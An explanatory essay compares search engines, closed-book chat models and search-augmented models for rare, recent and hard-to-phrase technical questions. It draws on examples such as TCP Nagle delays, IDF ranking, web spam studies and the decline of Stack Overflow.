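# Search engines and AI chat models for niche technical questions, and why training cutoffs matter

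## What a search engine and a chat model each do with a technical question

A search engine ranks existing web pages for a query and leaves the reading to the user. A chat model is a large language model, a program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text. People use it through conversation, and it writes its answers word by word. Google Search is the best-known search engine, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are chat models. For a common technical question, the choice between the two may hardly matter. It matters more for a niche one, such as a question about an error message that few people have ever seen or a function that changed last month. Every chat model has a training cutoff, the date after which no material entered its main training data. The model can't draw on anything published later unless the product around it looks things up.

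### Three ways of getting an answer

A search engine does most of its work before anyone enters a query. Google's guide for site owners divides search into crawling, indexing and serving. There is no central list of web pages, so programs called crawlers find new ones by following links from pages they have already visited or by reading lists that site owners submit. The crawler downloads each page and runs its JavaScript, because many sites need it to display their text. Google's systems then analyse the text, titles and images, group pages with similar content, and pick one page to represent each group. They may store that page in the index, a database on thousands of computers. When a query arrives, the engine finds matches in the index, orders them by hundreds of factors, and shows a list of links with snippets, short extracts from the pages.

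Search engines miss pages at every stage. A site owner can forbid crawling, some pages require a login, and Google doesn't guarantee that it will index any page. The only forum thread that explains an obscure fault may be missing from the results because the vendor shows it only to paying customers. Results can also be out of date, since the engine's copy of a page is as old as the crawler's last visit.

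A chat model without search works from its training alone. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, which came out in September 2026, Anthropic lists public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data that other models generated. Training adjusts the model's weights, the very many numbers inside it, so that the model gives high probability to whatever word really came next in the training text. (Strictly, models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Afterwards the weights stay fixed. Given a question q, the model computes a probability for every possible first word, the software picks one, and the model repeats the computation with that word added to its input. The probability of a whole answer w₁ … wₙ is therefore a product:

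P(w₁ | q) × P(w₂ | q, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | q, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The model does not open any documents during that procedure. The knowledge stored in its weights during training is called parametric knowledge, and an answer that relies on this alone is called a closed-book answer. Such an answer has no sources in the ordinary sense. If it contains a web address, the model generated the address in the same way as the rest of the text, so the page may not exist.

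The two tools also differ when the web has little or nothing on a query. Popular Science points out that a user of classic search can see this at once, whereas a chatbot is more likely to put together an answer and present it with confidence. A model can also write that it does not know, but the way it generates answers does not guarantee this, so how reliably it does so has to be measured.

A search-augmented model is a chat model that can search the web and read pages before it answers. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Web search tool*, the model can output a search request instead of an answer. The surrounding software then runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. This cycle may repeat, and the final answer includes citations. Anthropic estimates that a single-fact question takes one to three searches and a comparison takes ten or more. Retrieval-augmented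 generation, or RAG, is the engineering term for any design that fetches documents and adds them to the model's input before it writes.

A chat model that searches the web may rewrite the user's question before sending it to the search engine. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a researcher who asks for the latest on drugs that target CCR8 for cancer. ChatGPT might search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", look at the results, and then send a narrower query that names one compound and a conference. This helps people who don't know the right search terms, but a poor rewrite can bring back poor pages without the user seeing what went wrong.

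A model with a search tool doesn't always search. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information, and answers directly when it draws on stable knowledge, such as mathematics, science fundamentals and "coding concepts". The last example is a little awkward for technical users, since many coding questions that look timeless depend on which version of a library the user has installed. Developers can use instructions to influence when a model searches, and ChatGPT users can select Search themselves.

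### Which mode answered?

Few people now encounter search and chat as fully separate tools. Someone who "googled" a question in late 2026 may have read a list of links, a generated summary, or a conversation. Google places machine-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above the links for many queries, and offers a conversational interface called AI Mode. Google's *A new era for AI Search* (May 2026) reported that AI Mode had more than one billion monthly users a year after its debut, and announced that a follow-up question typed under an AI Overview would lead straight into it. *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode* (Kerns, 2026) reported in August that some desktop searches opened with the summary already expanded, which pushed the links further down. *Google's homepage is losing its iconic 'Google Search' button* (Mehta, 2026) reported that Google was phasing out the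 button by November, though pressing Enter still brought up regular results. *Google Search AI Mode Toggle Seems Pivot Like* (Schwartz, 2026) described a button in the search box, also from November, that switches between ordinary search and AI Mode.

The summary can draw on different pages from those linked beneath it. Google tells site owners that its AI features retrieve pages from the ordinary Search index, and that a page outside the index cannot appear in them. But the model also generates related queries, a technique Google calls query fan-out. For example, a question about a lawn full of weeds might set off separate searches for herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention. In *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, Google also announced a test of a control that lets a site withhold its content from the AI features without affecting its ranking elsewhere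 in Search. If the maintainers of an obscure tool used that control, their manual could appear among the links but not in the summary.

In chat models, "search" can refer to several systems. OpenAI distinguishes quick lookup from agentic search. In a quick lookup, the model sends the user's query to the search tool and passes on the results. In agentic search, a reasoning model (one that works through intermediate steps before answering) runs searches, opens pages and looks for text within them until it has enough information. A longer variant, deep research, can run for several minutes and draw on hundreds of sources. One of OpenAI's programming interfaces searches before every answer, while another lets the model decide, and a setting restricts the tool to cached or indexed copies of pages. A score for "ChatGPT with search" therefore means little unless readers know which setup produced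 it. A fair comparison has to state whether search was available, whether the model used it on the question, and whether it read live or stored pages.

### Rare questions and recent questions

People call a question "niche" when it is rare, meaning that few pages discuss its subject, or when it is recent, meaning that the pages that answer it are newer than the model's training data. Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models*, a short tutorial, groups the two together and describes model knowledge as solid on well-covered topics and thin on anything "rare, recent, or niche". That is fine as advice on when to be careful, but it obscures the fact that rare and recent questions need different kinds of help.

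A page containing a rare fact may well have been in the training data but left only a faint trace in the weights. Researchers call a fact that appears in very few training documents a long-tail fact. A larger or better-trained model might retain it, but better retention doesn't help with a recent fact that no page in the training data contained. The next model, with a later cutoff, may have the recent fact, while the rare one can stay rare for decades. Some questions involve facts that are both rare and recent, such as a new bug in the latest release of a tool with fifty users.

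Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives a training cutoff of January 2026 for Claude Fable 5 and July 2025 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A library version released in October 2025 could therefore be in Fable 5's training data but not in Haiku 4.5's, and both models would have to look up a version released in March 2026. A model's knowledge of a given subject may also stop earlier than the stated cutoff, which is why Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a separate "reliable knowledge cutoff".

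### Three sample questions

In Question A, an invented example, an obscure tool stops with the message "E4137 ring descriptor mismatch", and the user wants to know what it means. The question is rare, but the message is a good search term because hardly any unrelated page will contain it. If one indexed page explains the code, a search for the exact string has a good chance of finding it. The string may have appeared only once in a closed-book model's training data, or not at all. The model can still reason from the words, since network drivers keep lists of buffers called descriptor rings, but the resulting explanation can sound sensible whether or not it is right.

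In Question B, a program sends small messages over a network connection, each one takes about 40 milliseconds for no visible reason, and the programmer doesn't know what the problem is called. The question comes from a real case, described in *Why you should understand (a little) about TCP* (Evans, 2015). A colleague of Evans reported that every message sent to a queue on the same machine took 40 milliseconds, when the delay should have been negligible. Processor and memory use were low.

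The cause lies in two features of TCP, the protocol that most internet programs use to deliver data reliably. Nagle (1984), in *Congestion Control in IP/TCP Internetworks*, wanted to stop programs from sending one keystroke at a time, because each byte of text travelled with 40 bytes of header. Nagle's algorithm holds back new data for as long as earlier data remains unacknowledged. Separately, engineers at Berkeley had the receiver delay its acknowledgements, in the hope that a reply would soon go out and could carry the acknowledgement along. Brooker (2024), in *It's always TCP_NODELAY. Every damn time*, explains how the two block each other. Suppose a program sends a request in two small pieces:

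1. The first piece goes out, and Nagle's algorithm holds the second until an acknowledgement arrives.
2. The receiver has half a request, so it has no reply to send, and it holds the acknowledgement.
3. Both sides wait until the receiver's timer runs out. The acknowledgement then goes back and the second piece follows.

The 40-millisecond figure comes from that timer. In a mailing-list reply, Chris (2008) quoted a Linux patch that shows the minimum delay as HZ/25. HZ is the number of clock ticks in a second, so HZ/25 ticks last 1/25 of a second, or 40 milliseconds. Evans turned on TCP_NODELAY, which disables Nagle's algorithm, and the delays disappeared.

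Question B is neither rare nor recent, though it feels niche to the person who has it. Brooker writes that every builder of distributed systems he knows has lost hours to latency problems of this kind. The asker lacks the vocabulary to search for it. Evans had puzzled over the delay on and off for a week, and solved it by remembering an article about a pause of 200 milliseconds, which a search for "40ms" might easily have missed. A chat model accepts the whole story as input, and there is some evidence that language models help more with longer queries. Porat and Yom-Tov (2026), in *Active Learning of Approximate LLM Ranking for Energy-Efficient Retrieval of Long Queries*, took 50 topics, each in a short, a medium and a long wording, and had a language model re-rank the results of a keyword search. The model improved the results more for the long wordings than for the shorter ones. Their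 documents were mostly news text, and the model ranked pages rather than answering questions, so the result bears on question B only indirectly. Google also says its systems can recognise a relevant page that does not share the query's exact words, which narrows the gap between search engines and chat models.

Even the answer to this old problem can change over time. Red Hat's *Reducing the TCP Delayed ACK Timeout*, which covers a version of Linux for real-time work, says the default timeout has dropped from 40 milliseconds to 4. An answer that still gives 40 as the default on that system is out of date.

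Question C is also invented, and its only difficulty is that the model's information is out of date. A widely used library has a function fetch(url, timeout). Two months after the model's cutoff, a new release changes it to fetch(url, deadline). The library's API, the named functions and parameters that programs use to call it, no longer matches what the model learned. The question is recent but not rare, and the library's popularity makes the problem worse because the training data may contain thousands of examples of the old form and none of the new. A search engine can find the release notes, along with years of tutorials that predate them. A search-augmented model can find them too if it searches, but nothing in "How do I set a time limit in fetch?" suggests that the function has changed.

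### Where the three positions part

People who prefer a search engine argue that an exact query over an index of current pages leads to the original source, whose date and author the reader can check. Those who prefer to ask a chat model directly argue that it can identify a problem from a loose description and fit the explanation to the asker's situation, with far less reading. Those who prefer a chat model that searches argue that it is just as easy to ask and draws its facts from current pages.

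Much of the disagreement is about things that people can measure. Question A depends on how often a model gets a fact right when only a handful of documents mentioned it. Question C depends on how far a model's knowledge lags behind the present and how often that lag produces code that fails. Searching solves most of the problem if a current document in the input reliably overrides the model's older memory, but it helps less than its advocates hope if the model keeps reverting to the old form. A test of the model alone cannot show whether people with real tasks finish sooner or more correctly with one tool than with another.

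## The case for the search engine

A search engine can match the error message in question A to a stored page where somebody pasted it, without any information about the tool that printed it. Much of the technical case for search rests on this ability. Once the engine has found the page, readers can also see who wrote it, when, and who disagreed, which are the reasons people give for preferring search.

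### Why a rare string is easy to find

Search engines do this with an inverted index, which lists the pages that contain each word and usually the positions where the word occurs. To answer a query of several words, the engine fetches the list for each word and finds the pages that appear on all or most of the lists. It can start with the shortest list, so including a rare word reduces the work. When a user puts a phrase in quotation marks, the engine uses the stored positions to check that the words are next to each other.

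The engine then has to put the matching pages in order. The classic ranking methods, TF-IDF and BM25, score pages by the words they share with the query and, as *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes, leave the user to extract the answer. Both give each word a weight called the inverse document frequency, which in its simplest form is

idf = log(N/n)

where N is the number of pages in the index and n is the number that contain the word. Take an index of 10 million pages and logarithms to base 10. A term that appears on 10 of those pages has a weight of log(10,000,000/10) = log(1,000,000) = 6. A term that appears on 1 million of them has a weight of log(10) = 1. A match on the rare term therefore counts six times as much, and the ratio is the same in any base. A word that appears on every page has a weight of log(1) = 0 and drops out of the scoring.

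Suppose the code in question A's message, "E4137 ring descriptor mismatch", appears on 10 pages, "ring" on 1 million, and "descriptor" and "mismatch" on 100,000 each. The weights are then 6, 1, 2 and 2, and a page with the whole message scores 11. A general article on network drivers that contains the three ordinary words but not the code scores 5, and a forum post that contains only the code scores 6. So the post outranks the article, even though it matches one word of the query and the article matches three.

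That sum leaves out how often each word occurs on a page. TF-IDF multiplies the weight by some measure of the count, while BM25 limits how much repetition can add and corrects for the length of the page. Commercial engines add much more. *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (2019) describes how they weigh a word differently in a title and in body text, and treat the wording of a link as part of the page it points to. Even with these additions, the basic advantage of a rare string is that very few pages contain it.

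The user with the E4137 message might find that six of the ten pages are parts catalogues that happen to use the same number. Adding "ring descriptor" to the query moves those lower in the results. One of the other pages might be a thread where someone traces the error to a driver and a network card that expect rings of different sizes, and someone else replies that new firmware fixed it. The user can compare the version numbers in the thread with their own before changing anything, whereas a closed-book answer gives them no thread to check.

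### Who wrote it, and when

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, has argued for years that language models are the wrong technology for finding information. In *Situating Search* (2022), she and the information scientist Chirag Shah warned that using models to generate information threatens transparency and provenance, meaning a reader's ability to tell where a claim came from. Bender's *Information literacy and chatbots as search* (2024) gives the example of someone who types a medical question into a search engine and might get links to a university medical centre, WebMD, Dr. Oz and a patients' forum. The reader can weigh each source and, over time, learn which ones to trust. A chatbot's single answer removes that opportunity, even when the answer is correct.

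Bender also holds that a model's correct answers are correct "just by chance". That is hard to reconcile with models that repeatedly answer common questions correctly, but the argument about provenance doesn't depend on this claim. Bender concedes that programmers can catch many wrong answers by trying to run the code, though not necessarily security holes.

Programmers give similar reasons. In April 2025, davidkuennen posted *Do you still use search engines?* on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with software developers, reporting a complete switch to ChatGPT and asking what others did. The thread drew 335 comments. The commenters were self-selected and newer models have since replaced the ones they described, so the thread is useful for the reasons people gave, not for measuring how common those views are. One user, __d, wanted to see who was making a claim and in what context, such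 as whether it came from python.org or some blog. Another, theamk, said every word in good technical documentation is there for a reason. A summary can omit the one caveat a reader needs before using an API, and the model that wrote it lacks the information about the reader's situation needed to identify that caveat. Okawari valued skimming because something half-noticed during one search had often helped solve a later problem.

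The most detailed example in the thread came from adrian_b and concerned the history of chemistry. A 2022 journal article credited Andreas Libavius with coining "alumina" in 1597. This seemed wrong to adrian_b, who followed the article's bibliography to the original Latin and found that the word was an ordinary plural of *alumen*, "alum". The example shows that human authors can be wrong too, but the article cited the exact paragraph of its source, so a sceptical reader could check the claim.

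For technical questions, the date of an answer often matters as much as its author. A forum answer from 2016 might recommend a setting that the developers have since removed, but the page shows the date, and someone may have commented below that the setting stopped working after an upgrade. A closed-book model may have learned from that answer, the comment and the current manual, and it blends them into one undated statement.

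A search engine has no training cutoff, so release notes could appear in the results the day they are published if the crawler gets to them. People also use search to reach a page they already assume exists. The commenter wavemode gave the example of hearing about a new programming language called "Frob" and wanting its website.

Finally, the engine's list of results contains no invented text. If a function name appears in a snippet, the name is on that page. The AI Overviews above the links, however, can include invented text. One commenter in the thread described a Google summary whose detailed configuration instructions would have wiped a server. Another passed on the tip that setting the browser to add "udm=14" to every Google search address brings up the plain links.

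### How many different answers each tool gives

Ten web pages by ten authors should contain more variety than ten answers from one model. Wright, Masud and colleagues set out to measure this in *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), which they have since revised with newer data. They put 155 topics to 27 language models from four families (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI's GPT), using 200 prompt templates such as "write me an essay about" the topic, and collected 1.7 million responses. Another model split the responses into 70 million individual claims, and software grouped claims as equivalent if each implied the other. For comparison, the researchers ran up to 40 top Google results for each topic through the same procedure.

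They scored variety with a measure from ecology, Hill-Shannon diversity:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of all claims that falls into group i, and D is the number of equally common claims that would give the same variety. If four claims are equally common, D is 4. If one claim makes up 97% and three others 1% each, D is about 1.2, because almost everyone who asks will hear the same thing.

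Google's results had an average variety score of 3,110, which was 18.7% higher than the 2,621 averaged by GPT-5, the most varied model. Larger models were less varied than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues suspect this is because larger models memorise more. Letting a model work from search results raised its score by about 660 points on average, from a base of about 940.

The finding supports the case for search, but it applies only loosely to niche technical questions. The topics included democracy, the Berlin Wall and K-pop, and the researchers deliberately left out any topic without a reasonably good Wikipedia article. The measure also counts false claims the same as true ones, and few people read 40 pages on a topic. A wide range of claims would help someone whose program could be crashing for any of a dozen reasons, but not someone who wants the one documented meaning of E4137.

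### Spam and machine-written pages

The usual objection is that search results are full of rubbish. Sethi began *ChatGPT is not a reliable source of information* (2025) intending to argue for search, but lost confidence halfway through. Search had given more varied and more human answers about a French novel, but only after pages of paywalls, adverts and sites selling study notes. ChatGPT's research mode found the same handful of good essays without Sethi having to go through those pages.

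In late 2023 the programmer Dan Luu compared five search engines with the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-3.5. With no ad blocker, Luu typed six simple queries as a non-expert might: "download youtube videos", "ad blocker", "download firefox", why wider tyres grip better, why manufacturers keep making transistors smaller, and the snow forecast for Vancouver that winter. Luu decided in advance what an ideal result would be (for "ad blocker", the free extension uBlock Origin at the top) and marked scams down heavily.

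| | YouTube | Ad blocker | Firefox | Tyres | Transistors | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginalia | Ok | Good | Ok | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| ChatGPT | Very bad | Great | Good | Very bad | Very bad | Bad |
| Mwmbl | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Kagi | Bad | Very bad | Great | Terrible | Bad | Terrible |
| Google | Terrible | Very bad | Bad | Bad | Bad | Terrible |
| Bing | Terrible | Terrible | Great | Terrible | Ok | Terrible |

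The grades are one person's judgement, and three of them differ from those in Luu's longer notes. Even so, Google does badly. Its top result for the snow forecast was a local snow-removal company's prediction of heavy snow, when the official forecast was for much less snow than usual. Marginalia, which one person built, did relatively well, largely because it returned few scams and often returned nothing at all. Luu judged Google and Bing somewhat worse than ChatGPT for made-up or nearly made-up content, reasoning that a fabricated forecast is just as bad when a person wrote it.

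The test is now out of date, since both the model and the search results have changed. It also used the kind of query that attracts spam. Several of the six queries are broad and earn money for whoever ranks first, and none is a rare string. Luu thought most programmers knew how to search well enough to get good results for all of them except perhaps the tyre question. The need for that skill is a fair complaint about search engines as a public service, but it matters less to a reader who can paste in an error code.

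In a larger study of shopping searches, *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues ran 7,392 queries such as "best headphones" and "best anvils" on Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results. They collected the top 20 results in August 2022 and then roughly every two weeks from October until September 2023. Affiliate links, which pay the site a commission when a reader buys something, were one sign of trouble. They appeared on 29% of the pages from Startpage, 42% from Bing and 41% from DuckDuckGo, compared with 18% in a research engine that ranks with plain BM25 and about 2% in a large sample of popular web pages. Higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links on average.

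Bevendorff and colleagues found that Google's results improved somewhat on affiliate spam over the year, a less gloomy answer to the title's question than people tend to remember. Google's ranking updates pushed spam sites out, but some of the spam later returned, and the text on the pages grew more repetitive. It is unclear how much of this applies to technical queries. Explaining what E4137 means earns no commission, but the paper cites earlier work on "long-tail" spam, in which spammers make pages for rare queries because they face little competition there.

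Since then the worry has shifted to machine-written pages. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports that the firm Graphite found AI had generated 14% of the articles ranking in Google Search, and that these tended to rank lower than articles by people. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) found a similar share in Bing, but almost no difference in ranking. The researchers searched for 10,000 titles from wikiHow, a site of how-to guides, between February and August 2025. Of the sites they could classify, 13.6% consisted mostly of machine-written prose. These sites had a median position of 12, against 11 for other sites, and at least one appeared in the top 10 for 43.8% of the queries. The true share is probably higher, because the detector misses text from the newest models. It flagged none of the 67 test sites that the researchers generated with a commercial site builder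 in September 2026.

How-to queries are closer to technical questions than shopping is, so these are probably the most relevant figures available. Personal and organisational sites were seldom machine-written, which favours search for niche subjects. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) report contrary evidence in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled more than 5 million web pages, corrected for the detectors' errors, and estimated that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The figure was 11.6% on the sites with the best connections to other important sites and 27.5% on the least connected, a group likely to include the home page of a tool with fifty users. These figures include pages on which a person used a model to tidy their English, which is no reason to distrust a bug report.

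Chat models that search the web have the same problem, because they draw on the same web. *RAG Collapse* (2026) ran a detector on the pages ChatGPT cited when answering a set of test questions, and classed 38.9% of them as AI-generated in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. These figures aren't comparable with Graphite's 14%, since the questions and detectors differ. But they do suggest that bad pages are a weak reason to switch from a search engine to a chat model that searches the web. With a list of links, the reader can at least check a page's address and decide to skip the page.

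Search companies may not be able to fix this by adjusting their rankings. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025), an audit focused on subjects with few reliable pages, found no large change in the average quality of the sites returned over a period that included three core updates and two spam updates. Google has also had to defend its anti-spam efforts in Europe, and in *Defending Search users from "Parasite SEO" spam* it called a European Commission investigation into them "misguided".

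### Pages the engine does not return

A more serious difficulty for niche questions is that the formula log(N/n) counts only pages in the index. The University of Washington's *Preserving context and user intent in the future of web search* (2022), an interview with Bender and Shah, notes that search "is not actually comprehensive, despite the way that it's presented". Luu reported that Google often failed to return an obscure page even for an exact string that Luu remembered from it. This almost never happened in 2005, was rare in 2015, and happened a large fraction of the time by 2023. This is one person's experience, but it concerns the task search is supposed to be best at.

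Search results also change over time. In the *Data Voids* audit, only 35.7% of the links that Google returned for a query in October 2023 still appeared for the same query in March 2024. It helps to save a copy of the one page that explains a fault, because the same search may not find it later.

Some answers were never on an ordinary web page. Many software projects now help users in chat servers such as Discord or Slack, where crawlers without an account can't read the messages and a good answer scrolls out of view within days. Companies often keep their issue trackers, the databases where developers record bugs, behind a login. Public trackers are easier to reach, but a general search engine may hold only some of their pages, so the tracker's own search box is worth using, including for closed issues.

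For an error message, the best source may be the program's source code, if it is public. Searching the code for the exact message can fail because programs often assemble their messages from parts. The code might contain only the template "E%d %s descriptor mismatch" and fill in "4137" and "ring" when the error occurs. A search for the full message would miss that line, but a search for "descriptor mismatch" would find it. The lines just above it normally contain the test that triggers the error. If they compare the ring size that the driver requested with the size that the card reported, the user has learned what E4137 means, even if no web page explains it.

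## The case for asking a chat model directly

Searching the source code for "descriptor mismatch" works because the tool printed that phrase. The programmer in question B has no error message to copy and doesn't know the terms that lead to the explanation, such as "Nagle" and "TCP_NODELAY". The case for a closed-book answer is strongest for people in this position.

### The vocabulary problem

Furnas, Landauer and colleagues studied which words people spontaneously choose for things in five areas of computer use in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication* (1987). In every area, the chance that two people favoured the same word was below 0.20. If a system accepts only the one word its designer picked for a command, 80 to 90% of first attempts fail.

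Picking a better word does not help much. Let pᵢ be the share of people who would call a thing by word i. The chance that two random people agree is then

Σ pᵢ²

Suppose people use six words for the same thing, with shares of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The chance that two people pick the same word is the sum of the squared shares, 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.20. A system that accepts only the most popular word works for 30% of people, so accepting all six would more than triple its success rate. That is roughly the gain the paper reports in a passage that the blogger Durusau quotes, where rich lists of aliases improve success "by factors of three to five".

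Exact wording matters less in a web search than on a 1987 command line. A page contains hundreds of words, many people describe the same fault in their own terms, and modern engines match some synonyms. A failure rate of 80 to 90% is therefore far too high an estimate for web search. But experts write most of the explanations, and they use technical names. Forum questions help because people write them before they know the answer, in words that the next person may also try.

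A chat model probably closes more of that gap. Its training text likely included many accounts of the 40-millisecond delay, some from baffled programmers and some from people who named the cause. Describing the delay as a baffled programmer would therefore makes the model more likely to name the cause in its answer.

Suppose someone types in the symptoms that Evans's colleague reported. The processor is idle, so slow code is unlikely. The programs share a machine, so a slow network is also unlikely. The delay is the same length every time, which suggests a timer. A model can combine these clues, name Nagle's algorithm and delayed acknowledgements as the likely cause, and propose setting TCP_NODELAY.

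The asker can check this diagnosis. TCP_NODELAY is a rare string, so a search for it should bring up manuals and articles like Brooker's. The asker can also set the option and time the messages again, which takes a few minutes. If the delay is still there, the diagnosis was wrong or incomplete.

### Asking about one's own program

A chat model can fit its answer to the asker's program, whereas a manual describes a library in general. To fix question B in Python, the programmer needs to know why the delay occurs, how Python sets a socket option, and whether the queue's client library gives access to the socket, and these answers may be on three different pages. A model can combine them into a line of code for this program, or suggest joining the two small writes into one if the library doesn't expose the socket. If the asker replies that TCP_NODELAY was already on, the model can suggest that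 the queue, at the other end of the connection, may be sending its replies in two pieces.

On a forum, each of those exchanges could take a day. A Hacker News commenter wrote in July 2026 that people left Stack Overflow, the largest question-and-answer site for programmers, mainly because of the wait. The commenter said a general question there could go days or weeks without an answer, while a model answers in seconds.

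In *Why Do Developers Engage with ChatGPT in Issue-Tracker?*, Das, Mondal and Roy (2024) collected 1,152 ChatGPT conversations that developers had linked in public GitHub issue trackers. They sorted 289 of them by hand according to what the developers asked for. The most common use was ideation, or asking for ways to approach a problem. Debugging made up 17.65% and understanding code 15.22%, and developers often pasted in their own code. Checking facts was the least common use. In one debugging case, a developer reported that an automated test had flagged a missing package-lock.json file, and ChatGPT suggested the command that would create it.

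The developers don't sound very satisfied, though. Software rated the tone as positive in 47.37% of the conversations about refactoring (tidying code that already works), but in only 7.84% of those about debugging. Tone is a rough guide, since people whose programs keep crashing are unlikely to sound pleased, and the conversations were with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have replaced. Still, diagnosis is central to the case for asking a model directly, and these results support that case only weakly.

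In *Generative AI's aggregated knowledge versus web-based curated knowledge*, Selker and Wu (2025) had five people research a car purchase, a non-technical task, with Google, with ChatGPT (again GPT-3.5), and with both. Four preferred ChatGPT at the end, and the one who didn't cared most about accuracy. Selker and Wu judged that search engines were still better for "factual and niche knowledge".

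### Lookup and derivation

That judgement treats niche questions as requests for facts, and many of them are something else. Suppose a factory controller with a few hundred users freezes about every seven weeks until someone restarts it, and nobody has ever written about the fault. Many programs count the milliseconds since startup in a 32-bit number, which can take 2³² = 4,294,967,296 values before it returns to zero. A day has 86,400,000 milliseconds, so the counter runs out after

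4,294,967,296 / 86,400,000 ≈ 49.7 days

or 7.1 weeks. If the program assumes that the count always rises, it may then wait for a moment that never comes. A model that has learned this general pattern can suggest it for a device that appears nowhere in its training data. The suggestion also comes with a test. If somebody restarts the controller in week three for another reason, the next freeze should come seven weeks after that restart.

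Question B can also involve a small calculation. Someone might notice only that the program never gets past 25 messages a second. One second divided by 25 is 40 milliseconds, so this is the same symptom, but a page about "40ms" delays may not contain the number 25.

A search engine can find the general principle if the user knows what to search for, but it can't apply that principle to the seven-week freeze. A chat model can do both from one description, which is the best reason to expect correct answers to questions that no page answers.

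A derivation still depends on its premises, which come from the model's memory when it answers without looking anything up. On the Red Hat system where the default acknowledgement timer is now 4 milliseconds, a steady delay of 40 milliseconds calls for another explanation, unless someone has changed the setting. A model that learned only the old default could miss this.

A model also can't derive facts that somebody chose arbitrarily. In question C, the maintainers named the new parameter "deadline", but they could just as well have called it "max_wait". The number in E4137 is equally arbitrary, and so are most flag names and many default values. A model has to guess such facts unless it retained them from training.

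A model that guesses a name from its purpose faces the same vocabulary problem as the users in 1987. It should often do better than they did because programmers follow naming conventions, but those conventions also make its wrong guesses look right. For example, "--timeout" is a sensible name for a flag even if the tool doesn't have one. A careful user can take the diagnosis from the model and check the exact names in the manual.

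### The decline of Stack Overflow

Programmers who could describe a problem but not name it used to ask other people, and Stack Overflow was the main place to do it. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives these counts from the site's public database:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (release of ChatGPT) | 109,120 |
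| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,705 |
| August 2026 | 1,019 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

By 24 October, Stack Overflow's count of new questions for that month was 808, a pace of about 1,040 for the whole month. The figures vary with the date of the query. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) reported 3,314 for December 2025, and KIberblick's later query gave 1,175 for July. Deleted questions drop out of the database, which can explain a falling count but not a rising one. Either way, the site has lost more than 99% of its monthly questions since the peak.

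The monthly count had nearly halved before ChatGPT's release, and many programmers blame the site's treatment of newcomers. PPC Land mentions research in which 49% of 968 posts by new users met obstacles such as closure, no response or unexplained negative scores. Poleg adds in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that a moderators' strike in 2023 disrupted the count again, so generative AI can't account for the whole fall since 2022.

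To estimate ChatGPT's share, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared Stack Overflow with four sites where ChatGPT was a poorer substitute. Two were programming sites in Russian and Chinese, whose main audiences had no official access to it. The other two covered mathematics, at which it was then bad. They fitted this model to weekly posts:

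log(posts) = site effect + week effect + β × (Stack Overflow after ChatGPT) + error

The site effect absorbs lasting differences in size, and the week effect absorbs holidays and other events that affected every site, so β measures the change specific to Stack Overflow. The estimate of β was −0.163, an average fall of about 15% over six months (1 − e^(−0.163) ≈ 0.15). The fall estimated for each week grew over that period and settled at about 25% by the end of April 2023. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues treat 25% as a lower bound, since ChatGPT may have drawn some posts away from the comparison sites too. Questions alone fell by an average of 10%, so answers must have fallen faster, though the statistical evidence for the fall in questions was weaker.

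Posting on niche subjects fell less at first. Across 69 programming languages, those with more public code on GitHub tended to lose more posts. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, found a similar pattern in later data. They had a model grade the difficulty of a sample of questions, mainly about Python. Over three years, the share of basic questions fell from about a third to 6.7%, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%. Rarely used tags also gained share.

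If those percentages held for the whole site, advanced questions fell from about 16,000 in November 2022 to about 2,200 in December 2025. Their share of all questions rose because easier questions fell even more steeply.

Stack Overflow disputes this pessimistic view. Its reply, reproduced in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), cites a survey in which 64% of respondents visit less often for simple questions. The company adds that developers report asking more advanced questions and using the site to verify answers from AI. The survey is about habits and doesn't contradict the counts.

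The decline in public questions is an argument for choosing a chat model now. The only explanation for a fault that first appears in a 2026 release may be in a private chat history, which search engines can't crawl. A chat model that can reason from the user's own code loses less from the missing threads than a search engine does. Older subjects are less affected because the existing archive holds roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers, according to PPC Land. People also still ask questions on Reddit. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) rules out a fall of more than 3.4% in the information-seeking communities it studied.

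In the long run, the decline hurts chat models too, because it leaves fewer new pages to train them on. In 8s2ngy's Hacker News thread *New questions on Stack Overflow are down 77% compared to 2022*, one commenter reported that ChatGPT had explained a rarely used Git feature faster than search could. Another, paxys, replied that this worked "for now", because somebody had probably answered the question on Stack Overflow. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues doubt that machine-written text can fill the gap, and liken training on it to photocopying a photocopy. They also note that the company running a chat model owns its conversations, so they may help improve only that company's models.

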